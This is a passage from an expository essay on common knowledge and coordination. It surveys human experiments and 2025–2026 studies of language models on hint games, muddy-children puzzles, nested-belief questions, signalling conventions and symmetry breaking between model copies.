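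The online participants lost $1.59 per round. They finished with an average of $2.36, and more than half lost the whole bonus. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with money left. Another 122 players, students at the Technical University of Denmark, played up to thirty rounds without being paid for their results. They did somewhat better, especially those taking a course on multi-agent systems, but they too fell far short of what the office rule would have given them.

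About half of the players who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, compared with about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40. Players who arrived earlier rarely saw any problem in going. More than 80% of pairs met for coffee when both players arrived before 8:50, but nearly half missed each other when one arrived at 8:50. Experience hardly helped. After missing a colleague, online participants went to the canteen a little less often, but the failures then moved to earlier arrival times.

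After the game, Bolander and colleagues asked the players to imagine that they could have agreed beforehand on a safe time to go to the canteen. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that there is no such time. When asked about an arrival at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both players were in time. Bolander and colleagues point out that some of them may have meant "common knowledge" in the everyday sense.

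A player who went to the canteen at 8:40 was not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose her colleague always goes there at 8:30 and goes half the time at 8:50, which is roughly what participants did. The chance that he goes is then 75%. If she goes too and says she is 62.5% certain, the best available answer, she loses $0.84 on average. If she goes to her office, she loses at least $1.39. Always going to the office is the best rule for a pair, but it is a bad choice for someone whose colleague doesn't follow it. Lederman similarly argues that the generals can reasonably attack if they don't have common knowledge of each other's rationality. The players' answers after the game are harder to defend, because the question they were asked then let them agree on a rule.

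The two experiments seem to conflict. In the market, people clearly distinguished a loudspeaker from a messenger, but in the canteen they treated a few levels of mutual knowledge as though they were common knowledge. The results differ most at the lowest level of knowledge. Players who arrived at 8:40 knew that both were in time but not whether their colleague knew it, and about 90% of them took the risk. Bakers in the private condition were also unsure whether the butcher knew about the price, but only about 15% of them took the risk.

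The games differ in many ways, including the payoffs and how likely it was that the partner knew, but it seems especially relevant whether players were shown where the other person's knowledge stopped. The bakers learned exactly where the butcher's knowledge stopped from the messenger's story, and the arrows in the library cartoons showed the gap just as plainly. In the canteen, players had to discover it by imagining a colleague who imagines them arriving at another time. People may be more likely to overlook a missing level of knowledge when nobody points it out.

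### Two language models with the same stories

In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) ran an experiment on language models similar to the one with the butcher and the baker. To study whether models can communicate by hints, they used a game modelled on the board game *Dixit*. One player, the storyteller, secretly chooses a picture card from her hand and gives a clue to it. Every other player adds a card that could also fit the clue, and they all vote on which card was the storyteller's. She scores three points if some but not all of them find it, and nothing otherwise, so the ideal clue is one that only a friend would understand.

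Models playing without shared background usually gave clues that were too obvious. Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the better storytellers, every other player identified the card 59% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues then put the same ten little-known short stories into the instructions of two copies of a model, told each copy which other player had them, and had the pair play against two models without the stories. With the strongest models, the share of obvious clues fell by 30% to 50%. For a card showing a turkey, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro alluded to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories, and only its partner understood.

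In the next experiment, Ahuja and colleagues gave the stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and varied whether the two models were told that they both had them. The models remembered the last three rounds, so they could discover that they shared the stories without being told. If GPT-5 gets a clue that alludes to an obscure story in its own instructions, it can infer that the storyteller knows the story. If GPT-5 then votes for the right card, the storyteller has evidence that GPT-5 knows it too. A few such rounds could give both models good reason to treat the stories as common ground.

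| Model | Told that the other has the stories? | Total score | Points as storyteller | Clues that used a story | Awareness of the shared stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 27.1 | 5.4 | 96% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.4 | 6.0 | 83% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 29.0 | 4.8 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | No | 26.9 | 1.2 | 20% | 10% |

Without the information, GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories, and its points as storyteller fell by three quarters. Gemini kept using them and scored no worse than before, though its reasoning almost never showed any sign that it had realised another player knew them. Like Jasper and Horace at the bank, it benefited from a partner it didn't know it had. Ahuja and colleagues conclude that the stories influenced Gemini's clues without Gemini understanding why this was useful.

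GPT-5 had the better opportunity to find out that the stories were shared, because Gemini alluded to them in most of its clues, but GPT-5 hardly ever drew that conclusion. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of awareness is imperfect. It relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and GPT-5 provides only a summary of that reasoning. Still, GPT-5's clues also suggest that it rarely noticed, since a player that knew the stories were shared would have had good reason to start using them.

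Ahuja and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Lewis. The rounds gave the models reasons to believe that they shared the stories, but turning reasons into beliefs takes some effort, which the models may not have made. More computation might therefore help. The participants in the canteen may have had a similar difficulty, since they had all the information they needed to see that no time was safe.

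The comparison between told and untold models is less clean than the one in the market because the instructions differed in more than whether they said the fact was shared. The instructions also advised the told models to use the stories in clues that their partner would understand and others would not. The untold models read that the stories were niche and that other players might not know them. This warning gave them a good reason to avoid the stories, which could partly explain GPT-5's lower score. A cleaner test would give both groups the same advice and change only the sentence about who has the stories.

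Even the models that were told were told separately, each in its own instructions, with no announcement to both. The advice did imply that the partner might also give such clues, which hints at a further level of knowledge, but the game does not require one. A storyteller only has to know that her partner knows the story, and the partner only has to recognise it. The experiment therefore tests whether models can use and infer one level of knowledge about another player, but it cannot show whether common knowledge would have helped them more.

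These results come from models released in 2025, and Ahuja and colleagues note that newer ones appeared after they finished. They also did not have people play the game, so it is unclear how quickly two strangers would notice they had read the same stories.

### A key, a door and three criteria

A more direct test would be a task in which two agents must act together. Song, Hu and colleagues describe one in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, a short paper in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*. Several language models explore a grid, work out the colour of the key that opens a door, and then have to unlock the door at the same time. They communicate only by writing in a transcript they can all see.

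Nobody can check infinitely many levels in a transcript, so Song and colleagues propose to count a fact as approximate common knowledge when three things happen within a short period:

- The agents agree about the fact and about what the others believe about it.
- They say that they know the others know it, and the others confirm this.
- Nobody changes their mind about it for at least three turns.

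Song and colleagues plan to compare three sets of instructions. In the first, the agents talk freely. In the second, each must state what it believes about the key. In the third, each must also state what the others believe and acknowledge it when it knows that they know. They expect the third to work best, with agreement at 90% or more, but the paper is a proposal and reports no results.

A future version could fix two problems with the design. First, the third set of instructions includes a request for the acknowledgements that the second criterion counts. A model could produce many of them just by following instructions, so they would be poor evidence of what it has worked out about the others. Second, the agents are allowed to try the door only after they have met all three criteria, so the experiment could not show whether agents that fall short of the criteria fail more often.

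Another difficulty is that if all the agents read the transcript, and can all count on the others reading it, a message about the key is already a public announcement. "I know that you know" then adds nothing about the key's colour. It becomes useful when an agent might have missed or misunderstood a message, but in the basic design every message reaches everyone. Song and colleagues mention unreliable communication as a later extension that would test whether public signals are necessary. With that extension, the experiment would resemble the one with the butcher and the baker, particularly if some groups of agents received the key's colour in separate private messages and others in the shared transcript.

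## Language models tested on muddy-children puzzles

Anne learns something from Bob staying where he is only because he would have stepped forward if he had seen no mud. Epistemic logic guarantees that he would have, since an agent in a possible-worlds model knows everything that follows from its information. But a language model can have the father's announcement, the other foreheads and all the earlier answers in its prompt and still reply that it doesn't know whether it is muddy.

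### Early tests

In *MindGames*, Sileo and Lernould (2023) used epistemic logic to generate variations of the muddy children and related puzzles, and turned them into English. A model read a short text about, say, Alice, Bob and their father's questions, and had to judge whether a statement about what Alice now knows followed from it. Models at the time had limited success.

In *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (2024), the Bank for International Settlements found a more specific weakness. A model was given a puzzle that requires reasoning about what other people know. It solved the puzzle flawlessly in the wording available on the internet, but did poorly when incidental details changed. The bulletin took this as a sign that the model did not understand the logic. That was a reasonable conclusion in January 2024, but several later models handle new wording almost perfectly.

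### Seven stories with the same logic

Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, separated the wording of a puzzle from its logic. They used three classic stories, about the muddy children, the wise men, and islanders who don't know their own eye colour. They also wrote four new ones, about gymnasts waiting to hear who reached the final, patients after a health screening, tenants after a safety inspection, and singers with stickers on their backs.

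In each puzzle, a model plays one of ten agents. The prompt contains the public announcement, what the agent can see and who answered in earlier rounds. The model must reply "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". A program that tracks possible worlds computes the correct reply.

In the symmetric puzzles, every agent sees all the others but not itself, and a formula gives the solution. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy children know their state at request k − q + 1 and the clean ones one request later. If he says that at most q are muddy, the clean children know at request q − k + 1 and the muddy ones one request later.

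In the asymmetric puzzles, a random table of zeros and ones determines who sees whom, and no such formula applies. There are 100 puzzles for each combination of story and type, or 1,400 in all. The logic is the same across the seven stories, so a difference in results between stories cannot come from the difficulty of the inference.

Gabay and colleagues tested nine models. Four (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small and OLMo 3 7B) were close to chance even on the symmetric muddy-children puzzles. OLMo answered "No" 99% of the time. The table shows the other five models' macro F1 scores, which average a model's performance on puzzles where the answer is yes and puzzles where it is no. A perfect model scores 1, and tossing a coin between yes and no gives about 0.50.

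| Model | Symmetric, classic stories | Symmetric, new stories | Asymmetric, classic stories | Asymmetric, new stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The weakness the BIS bulletin described has almost disappeared in the top four rows. GPT-5 solved all 700 symmetric puzzles, including the 400 with new stories. But every model did much worse when the agents had different views.

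Claude Opus 4.6 may have scored low because the prompt asks for the answer before the explanation. Unless a model reasons before it starts to write, it has to answer without first working through the puzzle.

### Why counting fails

An example shows what changes when agents have different views. Anne, Bob and Cath are with their father again, but Anne can't see Cath. Bob and Cath see everyone except themselves, and it is common knowledge who can see whom. Bob and Cath are muddy, Anne is clean, and the father says that at least one child is muddy.

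Anne sees one muddy forehead, Bob's. If she used the counting rule from the standard puzzle, she would wait for the first request to pass and then wrongly declare herself muddy at the second. To answer correctly, she has to track the possible worlds, written as before with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, in the order Anne, Bob, Cath.

| Moment | Worlds left | Worlds Anne considers possible |
|---|---|---|
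| After the father speaks | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 010, 110, 011, 111 |
| After nobody moves at the first request | 100, 110, 101, 011, 111 | 110, 011, 111 |
| After Bob and Cath step forward at the second request | 011 | 011 |

At the first request, Bob would have stepped forward in 010 and Cath in 001, so when no one steps forward, those two worlds are ruled out. In the standard puzzle, this would also rule out 100, because Anne would see two clean faces and know she was muddy. Here she can't see Cath, so she would not step forward in 100, and that world remains possible.

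This affects what Bob can work out. If the world were 110, he would still consider 100 possible, so he would stay put at the second request. He and Cath step forward only in 011. When they do, Anne learns that she is clean, whereas she would have learned that she was muddy if nobody had moved. To interpret what Bob does, she has to consider what he can conclude from her silence, given that he knows what she can't see.

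With ten agents there are 1,024 possible worlds at the start. In one of the printed prompts, the father says that at least eight of the ten children are muddy, which leaves 56. The model plays a child who can see only six of the other children, five muddy and one clean, so five worlds fit what it sees. But to work out what the other nine children would have done, it also has to consider worlds it has already ruled out for itself.

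### Pattern matching or too much to keep track of?

Gabay and colleagues conclude that models succeed mainly by recognising a familiar type of puzzle and applying its solution. They call this pattern-based reasoning, and contrast it with working out what each agent knows. They acknowledge that the asymmetric puzzles are harder, but argue that both types use the same possible-worlds logic and that unfamiliarity also hurts the models' performance.

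The drop from one type to the other doesn't settle this question. Someone who understood every step in Anne's puzzle might still lose track with ten children and 56 worlds. The experiment has no asymmetric puzzles with only three or four agents, where there is little to keep track of but the formula still fails. It also has no equally long puzzles that don't involve knowledge. If models solved the small asymmetric puzzles and failed the long ones without knowledge, length would be the problem.

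The differences between stories are better evidence for pattern matching. On asymmetric puzzles, GPT-5 scored 0.34 with classic stories and 0.56 when the same puzzles had new ones, while GPT-5-nano's score fell from 0.28 to 0.08. Length can't explain either change. Gabay and colleagues suggest that classic stories sometimes trigger misleading associations. One possible source is that the random table also decides whether an agent sees itself. In a printed prompt about gymnasts, the four who answer at the first request are the four whose sheets include their own result. In the classic stories nobody sees their own forehead, so a model that relies on the story could mistake such an answer for a deduction.

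Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.04 and GPT-5 scored 0.34, worse than flipping a coin would. These models therefore probably answered "I don't know" often, which also suggests that guessing isn't the main problem. A model that answered a fifth of the puzzles, all correctly, and said "I don't know" to the rest would score 0.33.

A model that took the prompt literally could sometimes have a good reason to say that it doesn't know. The prompts list what the agents may rely on: the round number, the earlier answers and what they see. The table of who sees whom isn't on the list, and nothing in the prompts indicates that the other agents know it. If Bob didn't know that Anne can't see Cath, Anne couldn't interpret his behaviour as she does above. However, the gymnasts' private sheets leave a similar gap in the symmetric version, and GPT-5 solved every puzzle of that kind.

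### What the scores say about a partner

Under Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, agents are logically omniscient, meaning they know everything that follows from their information. Each of these agents therefore knows its own state when the model has to answer. The model's errors show how far its answers fall short of what the agents know by this definition.

GPT-5's results also don't fit a simple limit on depth. An agent that could follow only three levels of "she knows that he knows", for example, would fail at the same point in every story, but GPT-5's results depend on whether the puzzle is about children or gymnasts. To predict those results, a partner would need to know more than how deep the inference is.

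The test covers only part of what a partner would need to know about a model, because Gabay and colleagues question each model only at the round when its agent can first work out the answer. "I don't know" is therefore never correct. But the muddy children can learn from one another's silence only if they stay silent until they know. A model that always answered a round too early could do well on this test and still mislead the other players. The program also supplies the earlier answers in the prompt, so each model's nine partners never make mistakes. If models took all ten places, one mistake could lead the others to wrong answers.

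Suppose Anne's only partner is a model that would draw the necessary inference one time in five and otherwise stay silent. By the earlier formula, its silence raises her estimate of the probability that she is muddy from 50% to 56%. If her partner were GPT-5 and the puzzle were symmetric, she could be nearly certain that she is muddy, provided that GPT-5 also stays silent when it should.

### Nested beliefs in stories

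Other tests use direct questions about what one character thinks another thinks. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven short stories with true-or-false statements about the characters' thoughts, and collected answers from more than 29,000 people in Britain. "Theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others think, and the "order" of a statement is the number of mental states it involves, including the reader's own. GPT-4, which they tested in January 2024, did about as well overall as the majority of the people who judged each statement, and did better at the sixth order.

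This may not be strong evidence that models can handle deep nesting, because a long question about nested beliefs doesn't always need deep reasoning. Suppose Ben sees Amy put a cake in the cupboard, and after he leaves she moves it to the fridge. Amy thinks the cake is in the fridge, but she thinks Ben thinks it is in the cupboard. If Ben had stayed and watched the move with her, the answer to both questions would be the fridge, and so would the answer to every longer question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks Amy thinks. When something is common knowledge, all the levels have the same answer, so a reader can skip them.

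*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a measure. It takes each shorter version of a nested question (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on) and finds the last event that settles it. The number of different events is the question's effective order. Street and colleagues' sixth-order statements have an average effective order of 2. Hi-ToM, an earlier test, has questions up to fourth order, but only 2.5% of its fourth-order questions need four different events. For 85% of the fourth-order questions, the answer is the same as a shorter question's or is the object's real location.

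You et al. then wrote stories in which every level depends on a different event, and tested newer models in September 2026. These are the percentages of correct answers when the models had to reply without extended thinking.

| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
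| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The four models scored higher with extended thinking, averaging 60.5% at the fourth order and 57.9% at the fifth. They did better still when they only had to record who saw what and a program worked out the answer. Twenty human participants, who could not reread the stories, got 6.7% right at the fourth order and 11.7% at the fifth.

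When models go wrong, they often give the correct answer to a question with fewer levels than the one they were asked. You et al. examined two models whose internal workings they could inspect. At the fourth order, such answers made up 75% of Gemma 4 31B's errors and 50% of Qwen3-32B's. When the researchers blocked a model's access to the paragraph that settled the shorter question, its confidence in the wrong answer usually collapsed. Blocking the paragraph it should have used made almost no difference.

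Accuracy also depended on the form of the question. When the models chose from seven options instead of answering open questions, Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 92.4%, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed (55.4% to 58.3%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. It seems unlikely that Claude got above 90% only by eliminating wrong options. More likely, it could work out many of the answers it failed to give to the open questions. If so, the open questions underestimate what Claude can infer, and it would be risky to predict from either score what it will infer while doing another task.

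### Using the inference without being asked

An agent at work is rarely asked what somebody else knows. In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take that knowledge into account without being asked about it. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, Rufus. Deeper among the trees, Rufus stops beside a badly injured person. Mark checks the time and calls the dog. The question is whether Mark will next look for Rufus or phone for help.

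Mark doesn't know about the injured person, so he will look for the dog. This inference needs only one level of knowledge, but the question doesn't mention knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly in 71% of 500 such stories, Gemini 3 Pro in 70%, GPT-5 in 63% and GPT-4o in 51% (guessing would give 50%). Two people who each answered 50 questions got 92%. The models could write out their reasoning before answering. Newer models may do better, but these scores show that models can fail to make even a one-level inference when the question doesn't prompt it.

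*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) has models act, rather than only predict what a character will do as in that test. Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon, and win if they choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. If each knows the other's profession, "stitches" suits both. If only the tailor knows who the partner is, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession.

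Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, coordinated almost perfectly in the first two cases. When one player knew more than the other, most of the remaining models chose the expected word together only 20% to 30% of the time. The tailor often failed to allow for what the surgeon didn't know. In some games, the models correctly described who knew what but still chose different words.

When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt included an instruction to think about what the other player knew. That instruction supplies part of the reasoning the test is meant to measure. The prompts also state who knows whose profession, which an agent would normally have to find out for itself.

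GPT-5 solved all 700 symmetric puzzles. But in the card game described earlier, it had to notice for itself that another player had read the same stories, and it hardly ever did.

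## Agents that must guess each other's convention

The muddy children all understand their father's remark the same way, and the two generals agree on what "attack at dawn" means. Agents from different developers may lack this shared understanding. They can know the same facts, receive every message and reason well, and still fail because they interpret the same signal differently.

These agents lack a shared convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partners use the same one, such as driving on the left. Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without practising together first. Researchers test it with cross-play, which pairs an agent with one made independently. Results can look much better in self-play, where an agent plays with itself, because both sides have the same habits.

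### The cat, the dog and the lamp

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, study the problem with a small game. Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a wall, and on Alice's side there is either a cat or a dog. Alice moves first and can do one of these things:

- turn on a lamp on Bob's side, or leave it off, for free
- remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which costs 5
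- stop the game, which earns 1

If she hasn't stopped the game, Bob can guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. He can also stop, which earns 0.5. The two share all gains and losses.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and name it, and they score 5. If she signals with the lamp instead, they could score the full 10, but "on" might mean a cat or a dog, and the rules don't favour either meaning.

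Let q be Alice's probability that Bob reads the lamp as she intends. If he is going to guess, the lamp earns an average of

10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which is more than 5 only if q is above 0.75. If she has no idea how he will read it, q is 0.5 and the lamp earns nothing on average, so she would do better to stop at once.

Bob needs less confidence, because by his turn it is too late to remove the wall. He does better by guessing than by stopping if he is more than 52.5% sure that he and Alice interpret the lamp the same way. If both are 60% sure, Bob is right to guess, for an average payoff of 2, but Alice should have removed the wall. As in the generals' attack, the two only need enough confidence in a convention to pass a threshold set by the payoffs, not common knowledge of it.

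When the lamp is on, that fact and the rules of the game are common knowledge between them, but the lamp's meaning is not. A possible-worlds model of the game therefore needs some worlds in which Bob takes "on" to mean a cat and others in which he takes it to mean a dog. The usual model of the muddy children has no comparable worlds, such as one in which Bob thinks that "muddy" means clean.

### What the models chose

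In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini noted in its written reasoning that either reading of the lamp was arbitrary and that removing the wall was safe. It still lit the lamp, arguing that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 argued that a lit lamp is an active warning, so the "natural" reading was a dog. Its reasoning never mentioned stopping, and the pair lost 10.

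Pairs of different models generally scored well below the 5 that Alice can secure by removing the wall. In a later run, four models played five games per pairing, and unlike partners averaged 2.9.

Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times. As Alice, several models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, lit the lamp whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Perhaps the model starts afresh each time and finds a reason why "on" should mean whichever animal it sees. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they stopped when they had only the lamp to go by.

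More reasoning helped some models and harmed others. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to conclude that a shared convention existed. Three newer models removed the wall more often when they reasoned more, though the size of the increase varied widely.

| Model playing Alice | Removes the wall, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
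|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.2, an older model than GPT-5.6 Sol, removed the wall about 75% of the time, so a partner could not predict a model's choice from how capable it was. Some models also changed their behaviour when the lamp was red or blue instead of on or off, or when the rules were in German, although the payoffs stayed the same.

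Hayler and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 on nine simple games, pairing each model with itself. In seven of the games, failure rates ranged from 4% to 53%, which the researchers judged too high. Treating 4% as too high is a strict standard, but the games are so simple that a reliable agent should almost never fail. The experiments do not show whether the models misjudge their partner or overlook that nobody has agreed on a convention.

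### Partners that are copies

A model's habits might be enough if its partner shares them. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it always used the lamp for a cat. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the models that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. A model with a settled idea of what is natural could then have used the lamp and earned 10.

Most of the models did worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise lit the lamp for both cats and dogs. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, which had almost always removed the wall, did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. The models acted as though they shared a convention with their copy, but they did not follow any convention consistently.

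The same weakness appeared when models wrote programs that specify how both Alice and Bob should play. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.2 when both players came from one program. When Alice came from one program and Bob from another it had written independently, the average was −7.5, so the programs mostly read the lamp in opposite ways. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.5 and 10 in the same test, though each figure rests on only three pairs of programs.

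Copies of a model often behave alike without trying to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch, a separate line of work in the shared code. In another experiment, several agents gave their first short story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject.

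People would be unlikely to agree this often on a name they were free to invent. But if one of the 18 had bet that a randomly chosen other agent had picked the same name, it would have won 17 times out of 29, or 59% of the time, which is below Alice's threshold of 75%. No agent could have known even this figure without seeing the others' choices. Anthropic treats the similarity between agents mainly as a danger, because when they all make the same bad decision, an isolated mistake becomes a failure of the whole system.

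### What it takes to know a strategy

Agents can agree perfectly in behaviour and still lack common knowledge of a strategy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) gives a small example. Agent A has the number 0 and agent B has the number 1. They have told each other over a reliable channel, so both numbers are common knowledge. They must now settle on one of them. A's strategy is to take the minimum, so A chooses 0 but does not announce the choice.

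Suppose B is a copy of A and also takes the minimum. Both choose 0 every time, so an observer would see them always agree. But if B thinks A might take the maximum, B does not know that A chose 0. If B knows A's strategy but A is unaware of this, then B knows A's choice, but A doesn't know that B knows it. Each further level of knowledge about the strategy adds one level of knowledge about the choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that A's choice is common knowledge exactly when A's strategy is.

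Common knowledge is so important here partly because agreement is defined as common knowledge of the chosen number. If A and B only had to choose the same number, they could do it by luck, as Jasper and Horace did when they robbed their bank.

Other tasks need only a level or two. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, build stacks in ascending order from 1, and can give only a few hints. Suppose Alice sees that Bob holds a playable 1 and Cath holds the 2 that would go on top of it. Alice tells Cath about the 2. Bob can conclude that he holds the 1, because Alice would not have used a hint on the 2 unless somebody was about to play the 1. He plays it and Cath plays her 2, so one hint gets two cards played.

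Sierra Miranda and Studer use this move to show why higher levels of knowledge matter. Bob can draw the conclusion only if he knows Alice's strategy, and Alice can safely rely on him only if she knows that he knows it. If he knew her strategy but she didn't know that he did, her hint would still work, but she would be taking a risk.

Language models fail in a similar way. In a small version of Hanabi that Hayler and colleagues used, Gemini 3 Pro told GPT-5.2 which of its cards were 1s, because GPT-5.2 had just drawn a 1 that it could play. The hint also covered an older 1 that was no longer useful. GPT-5.2 assumed, as many human players do, that a partner only points out cards worth playing. It played the older card, and the pair lost their only life and scored 0.

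In principle, copies can have common knowledge of their strategy. Suppose it is common knowledge that A and B follow the same strategy and that each knows its own. Then either both take the minimum or both take the maximum. If both take the minimum, each agent can rule out the maximum because it knows its own strategy. Only one possibility remains, so the strategy is common knowledge.

For language models, the doubtful assumption is that an agent knows its own strategy. Telling a model that its partner is a copy is useful only if the model can predict its own behavior. To use the lamp well, GPT-5.2 as Alice would have to know what it would do as Bob, given a different prompt, and what it would have done as Alice if it had seen the other animal. It tended to light the lamp for both animals, which suggests that it knew neither.

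### When copies have to differ

Copies of an agent would fail at some tasks even if they knew their strategy perfectly. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo cars that meet at a narrow passage. One car has to go while the other waits, but each tries to let the other go first, so neither gets through.

Suppose both cars run the same program, the program uses no randomness, and their situations look identical to them. They then do the same thing at the first moment. Each sees the same result, so they do the same thing at the next moment, and so on forever. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) traces the impossibility of breaking this pattern to a 1980 proof by Dana Angluin about networks of identical processors. Common knowledge of the program would not help, because it would only let each car predict that they are about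 to get in each other's way.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared tasks in which copies of a model must make the same choice with tasks in which they must make different choices. They tested 13 models in single-round games without communication, and told each player that the other was running the same model. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 is what the players would get in a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

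The copies generally did well in games that reward matching. In games that required different actions, copies of several of the smaller models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5, which means they usually made the same choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in nearly all the two-player games. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test these two models in larger teams, where the remaining models did much worse.

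Randomness helps copies to differ, but there is a limit to how much. Suppose two agents each pick one of K targets, and both pick target k with probability pₖ. They pick the same target with probability

p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²,

where the sum runs over all K targets. It is smallest when all targets are equally likely, and then it is 1/K. With two targets, the agents therefore collide at least half the time, however they choose their probabilities. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that require different actions, which is probably too high for players who choose with the same probabilities. The copies played as players 1 and 2, so it may have used these positions to take different roles, although Sinishaw and colleagues describe the two players' information as symmetric.

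Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, varied such labels directly. Two copies of a model had ten steps to collect eight targets, choosing at the same time and without communicating. In one version they could take a target only if exactly one of them chose it, and in another only if both did. The researchers told each copy to work out a division of labour from what both copies could see, and then to do its own part. These are the shares of games the copies completed with the model's temperature, which controls its randomness, set to zero.

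| What tells the copies apart | Must choose different targets | Must choose the same target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 100% |
| The names A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 100% |
| The names Leader and Follower | 100% | 100% |

Raising the temperature to its highest setting brought the nameless copies only to 11.3%. Even with ideal randomness, they would finish in the minimum of four steps at most 27% of the time, because the chance of avoiding a collision is at most 7/8 with eight targets left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two.

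A name is useful only if both agents draw the same conclusion from it. With ordinary instructions, copies called Leader and Follower did not complete a single game at temperature zero. Both knew who the leader was but not which targets belonged to the leader, so they kept choosing the same target.

The same problem arises when programs written by different models have to share a narrow tunnel. In Claude Opus 4.5's program, the player heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that player goes first. Each program works well with a copy of itself. But if Claude's program controls the player heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait. If they swap sides, both try to enter at once and, under the tunnel's rules, neither gets through.

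Asking copies to predict each other does not solve this either. Yuan and colleagues found that agents predicted their partner's target more than 90% of the time when both had to choose the same one, but only about 30% when they had to differ. If each copy goes right because it expects the other to go left, they still collide.

Without names, the agents need private randomness. *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) points out that a random number both agents can see leaves them as alike as before. But if each car privately tosses a coin to decide whether to go, they take different roles half the time, so they need two attempts on average. Agents that can exchange messages do better. Patil and colleagues have each agent draw a private random number and share it with the others, and these numbers rank the agents. The agents must still know how to use the ranking, and here they learn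 that together in training.

### Focal points

People who have never agreed on a convention can often coordinate by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. When pairs of people are offered a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, many will say 1, 50 or 100.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured how likely two randomly chosen respondents were to pick the same answer. The models matched answers about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Models of the same family matched one another more often than models of different families.

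More reasoning did not help here either. GPT-oss-120B sometimes wrote a long justification and then chose the first option on its list, even though Aharon and colleagues had shuffled the lists. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and with that instruction they matched or outperformed people on both sets of questions.

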